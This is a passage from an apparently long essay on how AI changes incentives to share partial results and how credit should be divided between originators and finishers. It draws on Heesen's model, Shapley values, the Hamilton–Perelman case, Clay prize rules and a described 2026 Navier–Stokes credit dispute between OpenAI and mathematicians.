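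He also gives an example in which this fails. Two equally fast scientists work on a problem with two stages, each worth 16 points of credit, but the second stage takes only a third as long as the first. If both share, each can expect 16 points. If only one shares, the sharer can expect 15 and the other 17. So both hide, and each can again expect 16, but everyone else waits longer for the answer and the two may repeat each other's work.

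Heesen admits that credit in practice often fails to meet his condition. Rewards tend to depend on a contribution's social value rather than its difficulty, and the person who "puts it all together" at the end may get a relatively large share. AI can also cause the condition to fail, even if the rewards stay the same, by making the final stage much quicker than the rest.

### Share or hide

This example and its numbers are invented. Maya has a partial result on an open problem. A full solution is worth 1 unit of credit, and her partial result is worth c = 0.3.

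If she publishes now, she gets credit c = 0.3 for certain and has a chance s of still finishing the problem first, so her expected credit is c + s. If she hides the result and keeps working alone, there is a risk r that somebody beats her to it and she gets nothing. Otherwise she gets the 0.3 later and has a chance q = 0.6 of finishing the problem herself, so her expected credit is (1 − r)(c + q).

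| Maya's situation | s | r | Publishing pays | Hiding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her rivals are other mathematicians | 0.5 | 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.72 |
| A company can finish any announced problem in days | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | **0.72** |
| The same, with a greater risk of being forestalled | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | **0.45** |
| The company will probably solve it without her help | 0.1 | 0.7 | **0.40** | 0.27 |

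With ordinary rivals, Maya should publish, because they need months to learn the methods and she has a head start. But once a company can finish any announced problem in days, publishing gives away the solution and leaves her with little more than her 0.3. She should then hide the result, even at a 50% risk that somebody beats her to it.

The last row differs because secrecy helps Maya only if it stops others from solving the problem first. When the risk of being beaten to the solution rises above about 56%, she should publish at once, while her partial result is still worth something. Her choice depends on how much the company can do without her. If it is good at finishing what others have started but poor at finding an approach itself, announcing the result is dangerous and staying silent is safe. Silence won't protect her if the company can solve the problem from scratch.

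This suggests that AI will encourage mathematicians to publish quickly on some problems and keep their work secret on others. The problems on famous lists are already public, and a company can work through them whenever it likes, so a mathematician with a partial result on one has good reason to publish it quickly. Secrecy is most useful for a new question, or for an unexpected approach to an old one, because nobody else knows where to look.

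The calculation leaves out several reasons for sharing. Maya may enjoy talking about her work, or find a collaborator that way. Colleagues may think badly of her if they learn that she withheld a result. She may also get some credit when someone else finishes first, as the losing teams in structural biology do. But a doctoral student who needs one strong paper to get a job may fear being scooped even more than the calculation implies.

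### Tao's warning about rumours

In September 2026 Terence Tao argued that mathematicians had already reached something like the second row of the table. Willison (2026) quoted his warning on 9 September, just after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement and accusations that the company had scooped a rival team. Tao wrote that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, before the original project has had time to reach its potential. He thought researchers might now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

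Maya is guaranteed 0.3 for publishing a partial result, but nothing for mentioning in a talk that an approach looks promising, so in that case c is 0. Even against ordinary rivals, sharing the hint is then barely better than hiding it, with 0.50 for sharing and 0.48 for hiding. Against the company, sharing gives her 0.10 and hiding still gives her 0.48.

Heesen's work supports the same conclusion. His explanation covers only results big enough to publish, and he cites surveys showing that scientists share far less of their smaller contributions, such as raw data and details of methods. Talks, corridor conversations and hints about what to try next have always depended more on custom and goodwill than on credit. If researchers become more secretive, they will probably give these up first.

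Tao described an incentive, and he wrote only that it "may" now favour secrecy. People do not always follow their incentives, and mathematicians have strong habits of openness. Finding out whether those habits have changed would require comparing how early mathematicians post partial results, or how much they reveal in talks, before and after the summer of 2026. Counting papers would not be enough, because AI has increased their number for other reasons.

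An obvious reply to Tao is that scooping and secrecy are both old, and science has survived them. Galileo hid a discovery in an anagram, and Schawlow and Townes lost the race to build a laser partly because they had published their design. Heesen dates the norm of open sharing only to about 1665, when the first two scientific journals appeared, and notes that many scientists at the time still preferred secrecy. Journals helped remedy this by making openness normal and giving people a public way to claim credit for a discovery by sharing it.

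The reply is right that researchers have always had a reason to hide things, but it doesn't show that the reason is only as strong as it was. A human rival who hears a rumour must drop other work, learn the background and accept a good chance of failure, so most rumours used to be safe. A company that can attack a problem cheaply doesn't need to be selective. OpenAI's ten results of August took very little computing, although the Navier–Stokes proof evidently took far more. In terms of the table, the column for hiding existed before AI, but AI has reduced s.

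Nautilus' *The Public Cost of Private Science* points out that industry researchers can read academic work freely, while academics typically cannot use what companies find. According to a 2022 report it cites, American businesses spent $485 billion on research and development, nearly three-quarters of the national total. An academic who shares partial results with a competing company is in the position of the 15-point scientist in Heesen's example, facing a rival who reads everything and reveals only finished work.

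In Heesen's model, secrecy also has the unexpected effect of slightly helping direct competitors, because a rival who hides a result she should have shared is making a mistake. The people who lose are those working on neighbouring problems, who wait longer for something they could have used. Heesen predicts that they will complain most. Since AI can also move quickly into neighbouring problems, academics may now find it hard to tell which group they belong to.

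### Whether the community loses anything

Someone who only wants answers might welcome all of this. In Boyer's model, the community's interest is to reach the last step as soon as possible. A company that finishes every announced problem within days serves that interest perfectly, as long as people keep announcing problems. Juhász's argument about cancer cures would support the same conclusion.

Tao disagrees in a passage that Baker quotes. He writes that pure mathematicians mostly pose problems because human efforts to solve them have tended to develop the field, and seldom because they desperately want the answers. He thinks it can be a net loss for mathematics if AI alone solves a problem too early, especially with little openness about how. If he is right, Boyer's measure of the community's interest is wrong for much of pure mathematics, though it still works for something like a drug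 or a laser.

Tao also compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are mining. Baker is less worried. He has dozens of problems in his notebooks that the publicly available models could not solve in September, and he thinks he could easily invent harder ones if AI solved those. Their views differ less than they seem to, because Tao fears a shortage of good problems, the ones that lead to further research, and it takes years of human work to learn which those are. By Tao's reasoning, Baker's problems are now safest in his notebooks, but if more mathematicians keep their best questions private, the rest of the field will have fewer to work on.

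Both Boyer and Heesen suggest giving people more credit for intermediate results. That helps in their models but does little for Maya. With the company in the race and a 20% risk of being forestalled, her partial result would have to be worth 1.9, almost twice the value of the full solution, before she did better by publishing it. She will probably collect that credit anyway, a little later, so raising it adds little to the advantage of publishing now.

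Giving Maya a share of the credit when somebody else completes the solution from her published work is a much better approach. If she received a little over a third of the credit for the full solution, she would again expect more credit from publishing than from hiding her work. The company could still finish the problem in days, and she would have much less reason to mind.

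## Dividing credit between whoever starts a piece of work and whoever finishes it

A third of the credit would persuade Maya to publish, but that is only the share needed to change her mind. Her partial result might be worth far more or far less than a third of the solution. Working out what she deserves means comparing the originator, who supplies an idea, a prototype or a partial result, with the finisher, who turns it into something complete. Mathematicians were arguing about how to reward the two long before AI could do either job.

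### Credit for a theorem nobody has proved

In the early 1990s physicists working on string theory, above all Edward Witten, were making striking mathematical claims without proving them, and some mathematicians had begun to copy their style. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn welcomed the ideas but worried about the credit. They pointed out that mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result. If X announces a theorem with a sketchy argument and everyone accepts it as X's theorem, whoever writes the real proof is only "filling in the details". If X had announced the same statement as a conjecture, the same proof would settle a conjecture of X and might make its author famous.

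When a speculator claims full credit, other people avoid the subject, and it becomes what Jaffe and Quinn call a "dead area". The missing proof tends to appear much later, as a by-product of work on another topic where credit is still available. Bessis thinks much the same happened to the theorem on his last slide.

Jaffe had experienced this himself. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about quantum field theory that he was trying to establish. Two years later, with no sign of a proof from Russia, Jaffe and two colleagues went back to the problem and eventually proved the result in two different ways. Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement a couple of years later.

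Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label speculative papers as speculative, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". Authors would have to either prove everything or accept that "a major share of credit" would go to whoever supplied the proofs. Referees and editors would enforce this.

Their journal invited replies, and many were hostile. Michael Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), objected that André Weil surely deserved considerable credit for conceiving the Weil conjectures, whoever proved them. He also cited Hodge's theory of harmonic forms. Hodge's proof was faulty and better analysts later supplied correct ones, but mathematicians decided that his insight more than made up for the error, and he kept the credit.

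Albert Schwarz, replying in the same collection, agreed that speculation needed rules but denied that anyone could fix the prover's share of the credit in advance. In some parts of quantum field theory a rigorous proof is often a hundred times harder than the rough argument it replaces, while elsewhere the last step needs only "careful student's work". In 1987 Schwarz conjectured that the Jones polynomial, a way of telling knots apart, could be derived from quantum field theory. A year later Witten, who had not seen the conjecture, argued for it in a paper that hundreds of others built on. Schwarz thought his own contribution negligible next to Witten's, yet Jaffe and Quinn's labels would class both as conjectures.

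The physicist Daniel Friedan asked whether routine proofs, which get only a little recognition, should really get more.

Atiyah and Schwarz describe how to assign credit once a piece of work is finished, when everybody can see which step was hard. Jaffe and Quinn want credit promised beforehand, because a mathematician deciding whether to spend three years on somebody else's sketch needs to know that there will be some left to earn. Promising a fixed share is crude, and Schwarz is right that it will sometimes give a student too much credit for an exercise. But a fair judgment at the end can't encourage anyone to start unless they expect it.

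Both sides relied mostly on anecdotes, some of them doubtful. Jaffe and Quinn blame Poincaré's careless paper of 1895 for a delay of fifteen or twenty years in the development of topology. Morris Hirsch replied that this was not long in a more leisurely age, and that other mathematics was not yet ready to use the results. Jaffe and Quinn also present Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as a roadblock to other researchers, but Thurston, who wrote his essay in response to them, remembered a thriving subject. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed with him on one point, that speculators are part of a team and must be willing to share.

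### Hamilton, Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked how someone living inside a three-dimensional shape could tell that it was a sphere. He suspected it was enough to check that every loop in the shape can shrink back to its starting point. On the surface of a doughnut, a loop can fail to shrink because it gets stuck around the hole. Mathematicians tried for most of a century to prove that his test works.

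In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a new approach to the problem, the Ricci flow, an equation that evens out the curvature of a shape much as heat evens out through a metal bar. He proved that if a shape passes Poincaré's test and has positive curvature everywhere, the flow makes it rounder and rounder until it is almost a perfect sphere. Other shapes may develop singularities, such as a tube pinching down to nothing, where the equation breaks down. Hamilton developed much of the theory, but nobody understood the singularities well enough, and progress on the conjecture stopped.

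Grigori Perelman posted the solution online in 2002 and 2003. He found a quantity that only increases as the shape evolves, and used it to show that singularities come in a few simple kinds. Mathematicians could then cut out the bad regions and let the flow continue. He also ruled out the possibility that singularities would crowd closer and closer together in time and stop the process for good.

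The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) awarded its million-dollar prize for the Poincaré conjecture to Perelman alone, though its press release also described Hamilton as the driving force behind the theory of Ricci flow. Perelman turned the money down. CBS News' *Math Guru Perelman* reports that he gave the institute no reason, but told the Interfax news agency that he considered the decisions of organised mathematicians unjust and that his contribution was no greater than Hamilton's.

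Finishers rarely complain, as Perelman did, that the originator got too little credit. He has a good case, although Hamilton was not the only other person with a claim on the result. Thurston had proposed a much broader conjecture about three-dimensional shapes, which includes Poincaré's as a special case, and had proved it for a large class of them. The physicist Friedan had independently found the Ricci flow equation that Hamilton used, while working on quantum field theory.

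Perelman also left work for others. Science News' *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted* notes that he never submitted his papers to a refereed journal. According to Columbia Magazine's *Holes in the Argument*, the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau thought the brief proof was full of gaps and set two of his students to work on an alternative. An official at Yau's institute reportedly gave Hamilton over 50% of the credit, Perelman about 25% and the Chinese mathematicians about 30%, a total of more than 100%.

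Working together might have avoided all this. According to Hamilton's colleague John Morgan in Columbia Magazine, Perelman offered to collaborate before he had the solution, and Hamilton wasn't interested. Morgan calls that a mistake, though hard to recognise at the time.

### Three ways to divide a hundred points

Rules for dividing credit are easier to compare when everyone knows what each party could have done without the others. People seldom know this in practice, so this example and its numbers are invented.

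Olga (O) has an idea for a program that spots contaminated laboratory samples. She gets an AI model (M) to build a rough version, and Felix (F), a programmer, develops it into something laboratories can rely on. Here is the value of what each combination of the three would have produced, with the finished program set at 100.

| Who takes part | Value of what they produce |
|---|---|
| Any one of them alone | 0 |
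| Olga and Felix | 30 |
| Olga and the model | 60 |
| Felix and the model | 20 |
| All three | 100 |

The simplest rule gives all the credit to the finisher, so Felix gets 100. This gives people a strong reason to finish work, but Olga gets nothing, even though Felix and the model would have made something worth only 20 without her idea.

Another rule gives each party credit for what would have been lost without them, often called their counterfactual impact. Without Olga the value drops from 100 to 20, so she gets 80. By the same reasoning Felix gets 40 and the model gets 70. Each number correctly measures that party's counterfactual impact, but they add up to 190 because several parties were essential to the same points, and the rule counts those points once for each of them. The total can also be too low. If two teams would each have proved a theorem in the same week, then without one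 of them, the other would still have proved it, so both get zero credit even though the theorem was proved.

The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. If the parties join a project one at a time, what each adds depends on who has already joined. Shapley's method therefore credits each party with the average of what it adds across every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | Olga adds | Felix adds | The model adds |
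|---|---|---|---|
| Olga, Felix, model | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Olga, model, Felix | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Felix, Olga, model | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Felix, model, Olga | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Model, Olga, Felix | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Model, Felix, Olga | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **41.7** | **21.7** | **36.7** |

Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. Shapley proved that averaging in this way is the only method that shares out exactly the total, treats interchangeable parties equally, gives nothing to anyone who never adds anything, and, when two projects are combined into one, gives each party the sum of its shares in the two.

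This makes the Shapley value a good way to divide something fixed, such as prize money. Counterfactual impact is better for deciding whether to take part. Suppose Olga and the model are already committed, and hiring Felix would cost 30. He would add 40, so he is worth hiring, even though his Shapley value is only 21.7.

But counterfactual impact can mislead people who are all deciding at once. Suppose that three charities pay for Olga, Felix and the model, at costs of 70, 35 and 60. They calculate that 80, 40 and 70 respectively would be lost without their grants, so each concludes that it is spending its money well. Together they have spent 165 on a program worth 100. If they had compared their costs with the Shapley values, all three would have refused to pay.

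The simplest assumption is that neither Hamilton's work nor Perelman's had any value without the other's. If the proof is worth 100, the Shapley value then gives each man 50, which fits Perelman's opinion that his contribution was no greater than Hamilton's. That assumption is unfair to Hamilton, who had already proved important theorems before Perelman's work. If those theorems were worth 20 on their own, Hamilton gets 60 and Perelman gets 40.

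These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, however. If Thurston also counts as indispensable, and nobody's work has any value without the others', each of the three gets a third, so Hamilton's share drops from a half to a third although his work is the same. The answer also depends on whether somebody else would have finished the proof by 2015, which nobody knows. And the Shapley value ignores effort, so someone who had the crucial idea in a moment gets as much credit as someone who spent seven years on it. It is most useful for making people say what they think each party could have done alone, since that is usually what they disagree about.

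### Who should get the model's share

The model in the example earns 36.7 points, which are of no use to it. Mandelbrot, the mathematician best known for his work on fractals, complained about something similar in 1994. In his reply to Jaffe and Quinn, he mocked mathematicians for writing that "the computer has shown" something, and asked whether they meant the computer by itself or some technician they hadn't bothered to mention.

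A paper can record what the model did without rewarding it. But if people are sharing a prize, the model's 36.7 points have to go to somebody, and who should get them depends on who controls the model.

If anyone can use the model for a small fee, it makes little sense to treat it as a separate party, because it is always available. Olga can then produce 60 without Felix, and Felix can produce 20 without Olga. The Shapley values for just the two of them are 70 for Olga and 30 for Felix. Most of the model's share goes to Olga, because she can do more with it than he can. This supports Fortnow's view that a released model is a tool.

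A company that keeps the model to itself can refuse to take part, so it has a claim to the 36.7 points. If its own staff also do Felix's job, the company can produce 20 alone and Olga can produce nothing alone, so she gets 40 and the company gets 60. An originator who loses a race to an AI company's private model might therefore deserve a large minority of the credit even if she did none of the finishing, whereas she would get nothing under the rule that gives everything to the finisher.

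A company shouldn't get more credit by counting its AI agents separately. Suppose a theorem needs both Olga's idea and a company's model, and neither is any use alone. Olga and the company each get 50% of the credit. If the company divides the same work among nine agents, all indispensable, and each counts as a party, Olga's share falls to 10%. Whoever divides the credit should count the people and organisations that could have refused to take part, however many machines they were running.

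Researchers whose papers are in the training data are harder to credit. Removing any one paper would make almost no difference to the model, but removing all of them would leave no model. In principle, the Shapley value could give each researcher a tiny share of the credit, but nobody could calculate it. Funding the whole field might be a fairer way to repay most of them.

### When finishing becomes cheap

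Suppose a better model comes out, and Olga can use it to produce something worth 95 without Felix. The table shows the resulting Shapley values, again treating the model as a separate party. In the last row, the model is good enough that Felix can also reach 95 with it, without Olga's idea.

| What the model can do | Olga | Felix | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a rough version of Olga's idea | 41.7 | 21.7 | 36.7 |
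| Build a nearly finished version of Olga's idea | 47.5 | 10.0 | 42.5 |
| Build a nearly finished version without Olga's idea | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

In the middle row, Felix adds only the last 5 points, but a rule that gives all the credit to the finisher would still give him 100. That rule was tolerable when finishing took years of skilled work, because the finisher had usually earned much of the credit. When finishing takes an afternoon, the rule mostly rewards people for watching what others announce. However, Olga's claim to a share depends on her idea being hard to replace. If the model can succeed without it, as in the last row, she has much less reason to complain when somebody else finishes first.

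Jaffe and Quinn wanted to reserve a major share of the credit for the prover because otherwise nobody would do the hard, unglamorous part, which in 1993 was the proof. When a model can complete an announced partial result in days, that incentive is no longer needed, so mathematics now needs to protect Maya's incentive to announce a partial result.

Laboratory science may be moving in the opposite direction. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect the cost of producing hypotheses to approach zero while the cost of testing them stays high. Computers can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but somebody still has to make and measure them. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market, and point out that a molecule proposed by an AI system is only the starting point for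 what may be a decade of trials. If hundreds of models could have suggested the same molecule, whoever ran the trials deserves most of the credit, so Jaffe and Quinn's rule fits drug development in 2026 better than it fits mathematics.

Jaffe and Quinn's remedy may still fit one part of mathematics. Somebody has to turn the enormous Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis into an argument that people can follow. If the people who produced the code receive all the credit, Jaffe and Quinn would expect another dead area. They would promise the explainers a major share now, before anyone has to decide whether to start.

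### How the Clay Mathematics Institute divides a million dollars

Jaffe later had the chance to apply ideas about credit when he helped found the Clay Mathematics Institute and create its prizes. In 2000 the institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems, including the Poincaré conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. In Harvard Magazine's *Stubborn Theorems* (2001), Jaffe said that anyone who solved one of the problems would be in mathematics books 500 years later, and that most mathematicians cared much more about that than about the money. A prize committee can decide how to divide the money, but it has little control over whose name the theorem carries.

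The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) sets out a slow procedure. A reputable refereed journal must normally publish the solution, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians in general must come to accept the result. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and decides after reading the committee's report.

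The institute can give the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give no prize at all. It also promises to "pay special attention" to whether the solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier. If it does, the institute may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or include its author in the award, but it need not do either, and the rules contain no formula.

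Hamilton's case shows how little such attention can amount to. The 2010 press release explains his work over several paragraphs, but the citation is a single sentence that names only Perelman.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for either of this year's solutions. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on 11 September, it referred readers to its rules for "assigning credit" and described the process as deliberately unhurried. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, it called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance. It conceded that the rules come from a time when computers and formal verification were far less developed, but maintained that the principles behind them remain valid. Those principles concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", so a Lean check does not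 shorten the wait. Because of the two-year rule, the institute is unlikely to award either prize before late 2028.

Neither statement addresses who should get the credit, which will be hard to decide for Navier–Stokes. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. The prize rules refer to a "person", an "author" and "solvers" with heirs. Those words suggest human beings, although lawyers often count a company as a person. The institute may also withhold a prize if it cannot settle who deserves it, which could matter here because of the accusations of scooping.

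The clause about earlier insights might let the institute reward people whose work led to a solution. The day after the September statement, a Mastodon user called theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted it and imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, because their research programme had led to the solution and the institute can't give a prize to an AI. The idea is attractive because it would give originators the reward that Perelman wanted for Hamilton. But the clause allows the institute to include an earlier author "in the award", which seems to assume that there is a solver to share it with. If the institute decides that OpenAI cannot be a solver, it might have to interpret its own rules loosely to pay anyone else.

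Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), based on an Estonian radio commentary, reports that OpenAI will not seek the Millennium Prize and wants recognition for its models instead. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, does not accept direct submissions and relies on the published literature. If OpenAI never sends the paper to a journal, the institute may never have to decide how to divide the credit.

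Waiting until 2028 will give experts a much better idea of which steps were hard and which came from earlier work, and Atiyah and Schwarz wanted credit to depend on that. Waiting does much less for somebody who has a partial result today and is wondering whether to publish it. The rules offer her only the possibility of a share, at the discretion of a body that does not explain its decisions and can keep its deliberations secret for fifty years.

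## The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, using a private model, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had published closely related results about twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In a statement released with the papers, Buckmaster said that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work. Both teams had built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed over several years.

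### Forced and unforced fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity at each point and p is its pressure, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the forces on it: differences in pressure, friction within the fluid (ν is the viscosity, high for honey and low for water), and an outside force f, such as gravity or a propeller. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means the fluid keeps its volume. Without the friction term, these become the Euler equations. Without f, the equations are unforced, and nothing outside the fluid affects it once it is moving.

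Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call blowup. The Clay Institute will accept a proof of any one of four statements. According to statements A and B, an unforced fluid never blows up, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats in every direction (B). According to C and D, a smooth force can make a fluid blow up in those same two settings. OpenAI proved C and D.

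Choosing the force makes blowup easier to arrange, but it also allows trivial examples, because any motion solves the equation for some force. We can compute every other term and let f be whatever is left over. For example, suppose a single changing number u obeys u′ = −u + f, and we want it to follow u = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. The force must then be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which is also infinite at time 1, so u blows up only because the force does. If the equation is u′ = u² + f instead, the same u needs no force, because it drives its own growth. The prize problem excludes the trivial examples by requiring a smooth force, which stays finite and has no jumps or kinks, either in the force itself or in any of its derivatives.

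In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches out as it shrinks. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become huge but cancel in a precise way, which leaves a smooth force. Whether an unforced fluid could blow up was a separate and harder question. This is who announced what:

| | With a smooth force | With no force |
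|---|---|---|
| **Euler** (no friction) | Buckmaster and Alpöge, September | OpenAI, September; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, November |
| **Navier–Stokes** (friction) | OpenAI, September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

Tao (2026) discusses the November results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He describes the Euler proof as human-readable and notes that its authors had heavy help from AI. He considers the Navier–Stokes result less digested.

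### The method both teams started from

In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a blowup of the Euler equations inside a cylinder, and similar techniques came to dominate the subject. Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, used no computers. Quanta Magazine reports that this made the two of them oddballs in the area and that Córdoba likes to joke that he doesn't use AI because he has Luis.

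Their idea is to build a solution in layers, starting with a broad swirl that has a tiny ripple on it. The swirl stretches the ripple, which grows exponentially until, just before the blowup, it dominates and acts as the swirl for a still finer ripple. Repeating this step infinitely often produces a singularity. Tao (2026) explains that the method works because the ripples barely disturb the larger motion beneath them. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough.

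By 2023 the pair had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes how they and Fan Zheng then extended the construction to a form of Navier–Stokes with much weaker friction. The force in that result had slightly more than one derivative, whereas the prize problem requires infinitely many. Both AI-assisted teams went from the rough force to a smooth one.

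Buckmaster wrote that the basic idea of the programme belonged to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, not to him, Alpöge or a language model, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told the magazine that he was very happy for Buckmaster, though "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

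According to the European Mathematical Society, OpenAI's paper cites work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng in references 6 to 8, and its proof follows a strategy closely related to theirs. The main text of OpenAI's public announcement, however, names Navier, Stokes and Jean Leray, who worked on the problem in 1934, but neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa. Specialists will find the credit in the paper's references, but journalists and the public, who read the announcement instead, had to learn the names from other people.

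### A rumour and 88 hours

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked together for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster calls it a purely personal collaboration, with no agreement between their employers. By his account, progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the related Boussinesq equations. They had checked the proof in Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof the most horrendous he had ever read. He and Alpöge worked around the clock to make it readable so that people would see a normal mathematical argument first.

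OpenAI's effort took less than a week. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and on 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones, giving different groups different versions of each problem, including all four statements for Navier–Stokes. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup for the unforced Euler equations, which the company had included as an easier problem. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful findings between groups.

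A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the whole effort's 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.

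The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem was wrong. It still set off a huge AI effort, which supports Tao's warning that rumours can now do this. Willison sees the same thing in computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw can be enough for an attacker's agents to find it.

Rumours had also reached Buckmaster and Alpöge. On 3 September Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the gossip was probably about him, that the project was not an Anthropic effort, and that he and Alpöge would soon post their work. He did not name the problem. The friendly reply he quotes offered computing power and suggested that more details would help to "avoid competing here". The quoted passage does not mention that OpenAI's agents had been running for two days, though its writer may not have known.

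If the pair had posted the Lean proof on 22 August, their claim to forced Euler would have been public before any rumour spread, although a company with enough agents could then have used their proof to start on Navier–Stokes. Instead they kept quiet for two weeks to improve the writing, and had to publish in a hurry anyway. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". The pair still did better than Maya, the invented mathematician, who loses everything if somebody beats her while she is hiding a result. OpenAI had solved a different problem and recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler, but their caution lost them the chance to take the next step first.

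### Two accounts of the calls on 6 September

Buckmaster spoke twice on Sunday 6 September with two OpenAI mathematicians, including Sébastien Bubeck. Alpöge did not join the calls. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both sides' accounts and notes that no independent process has tested either.

OpenAI and Buckmaster agree on more than the headlines suggested. OpenAI told Buckmaster that an internal model had proved blowup with a smooth force, and it offered him and Alpöge substantial credit. Bubeck's first text to Alpöge, which Bubeck has confirmed, promised the pair "all the academic accolades". Bubeck believed at the time that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned on the call that they had solved Euler. OpenAI continued to make offers after that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company proposed that the pair publish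 first, that it would suggest they receive the prize, and that Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewritten proof. Buckmaster describes much the same offers and says he declined them.

Bubeck and Buckmaster disagree about how much people contributed to the proof. Bubeck's text described it as having "very little human input", which Buckmaster says was untrue. By his account, OpenAI first said that the model had received only the problem statement, but corrections that Bubeck's colleagues sent during the call revealed that a whole team had worked on the problem, started with the unforced version, tried easier problems and used an "insane amount of compute". OpenAI confirmed most of those details in its announcement two days later. Bubeck adds, however, that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. Both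 descriptions can be accurate, because people decided which problems to attack, moved thousands of agents between them and passed results around, while the agents supplied the argument.

The most personal dispute is about Alpöge. Buckmaster says that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and complained that it would all be simple if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic. Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from authorship of his own work. He says his remark about Anthropic concerned the proposed rewrite of OpenAI's proof, because he thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster's complaint directly follows his description of that proposal, so the two men may mean the same paper. If so, they disagree about whether leaving Alpöge off it was fair. Bubeck also says that Buckmaster and Alpöge had admitted using Anthropic's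 internal models for the Euler proof, and that he therefore couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster's statement mentions Claude without saying which version.

Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?", then warned that he did not have to be nice. Bubeck says he had just faced "a litany of slander", including a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. He has apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words" and says he withdrew the remark about Buckmaster's career at once. Altman wrote that Bubeck and everyone else at OpenAI had acted with integrity.

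The proposed rewrite was not obviously improper. If Buckmaster had understood the proof, rewritten it and taken responsibility for it, he would have done the kind of work that Gowers and Weinreich want mathematicians to reward. But he had not seen the proof when OpenAI made the offer, and accepting would have meant joining OpenAI's announcement on the company's terms and without his collaborator.

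### Drafts in a competitor's tool

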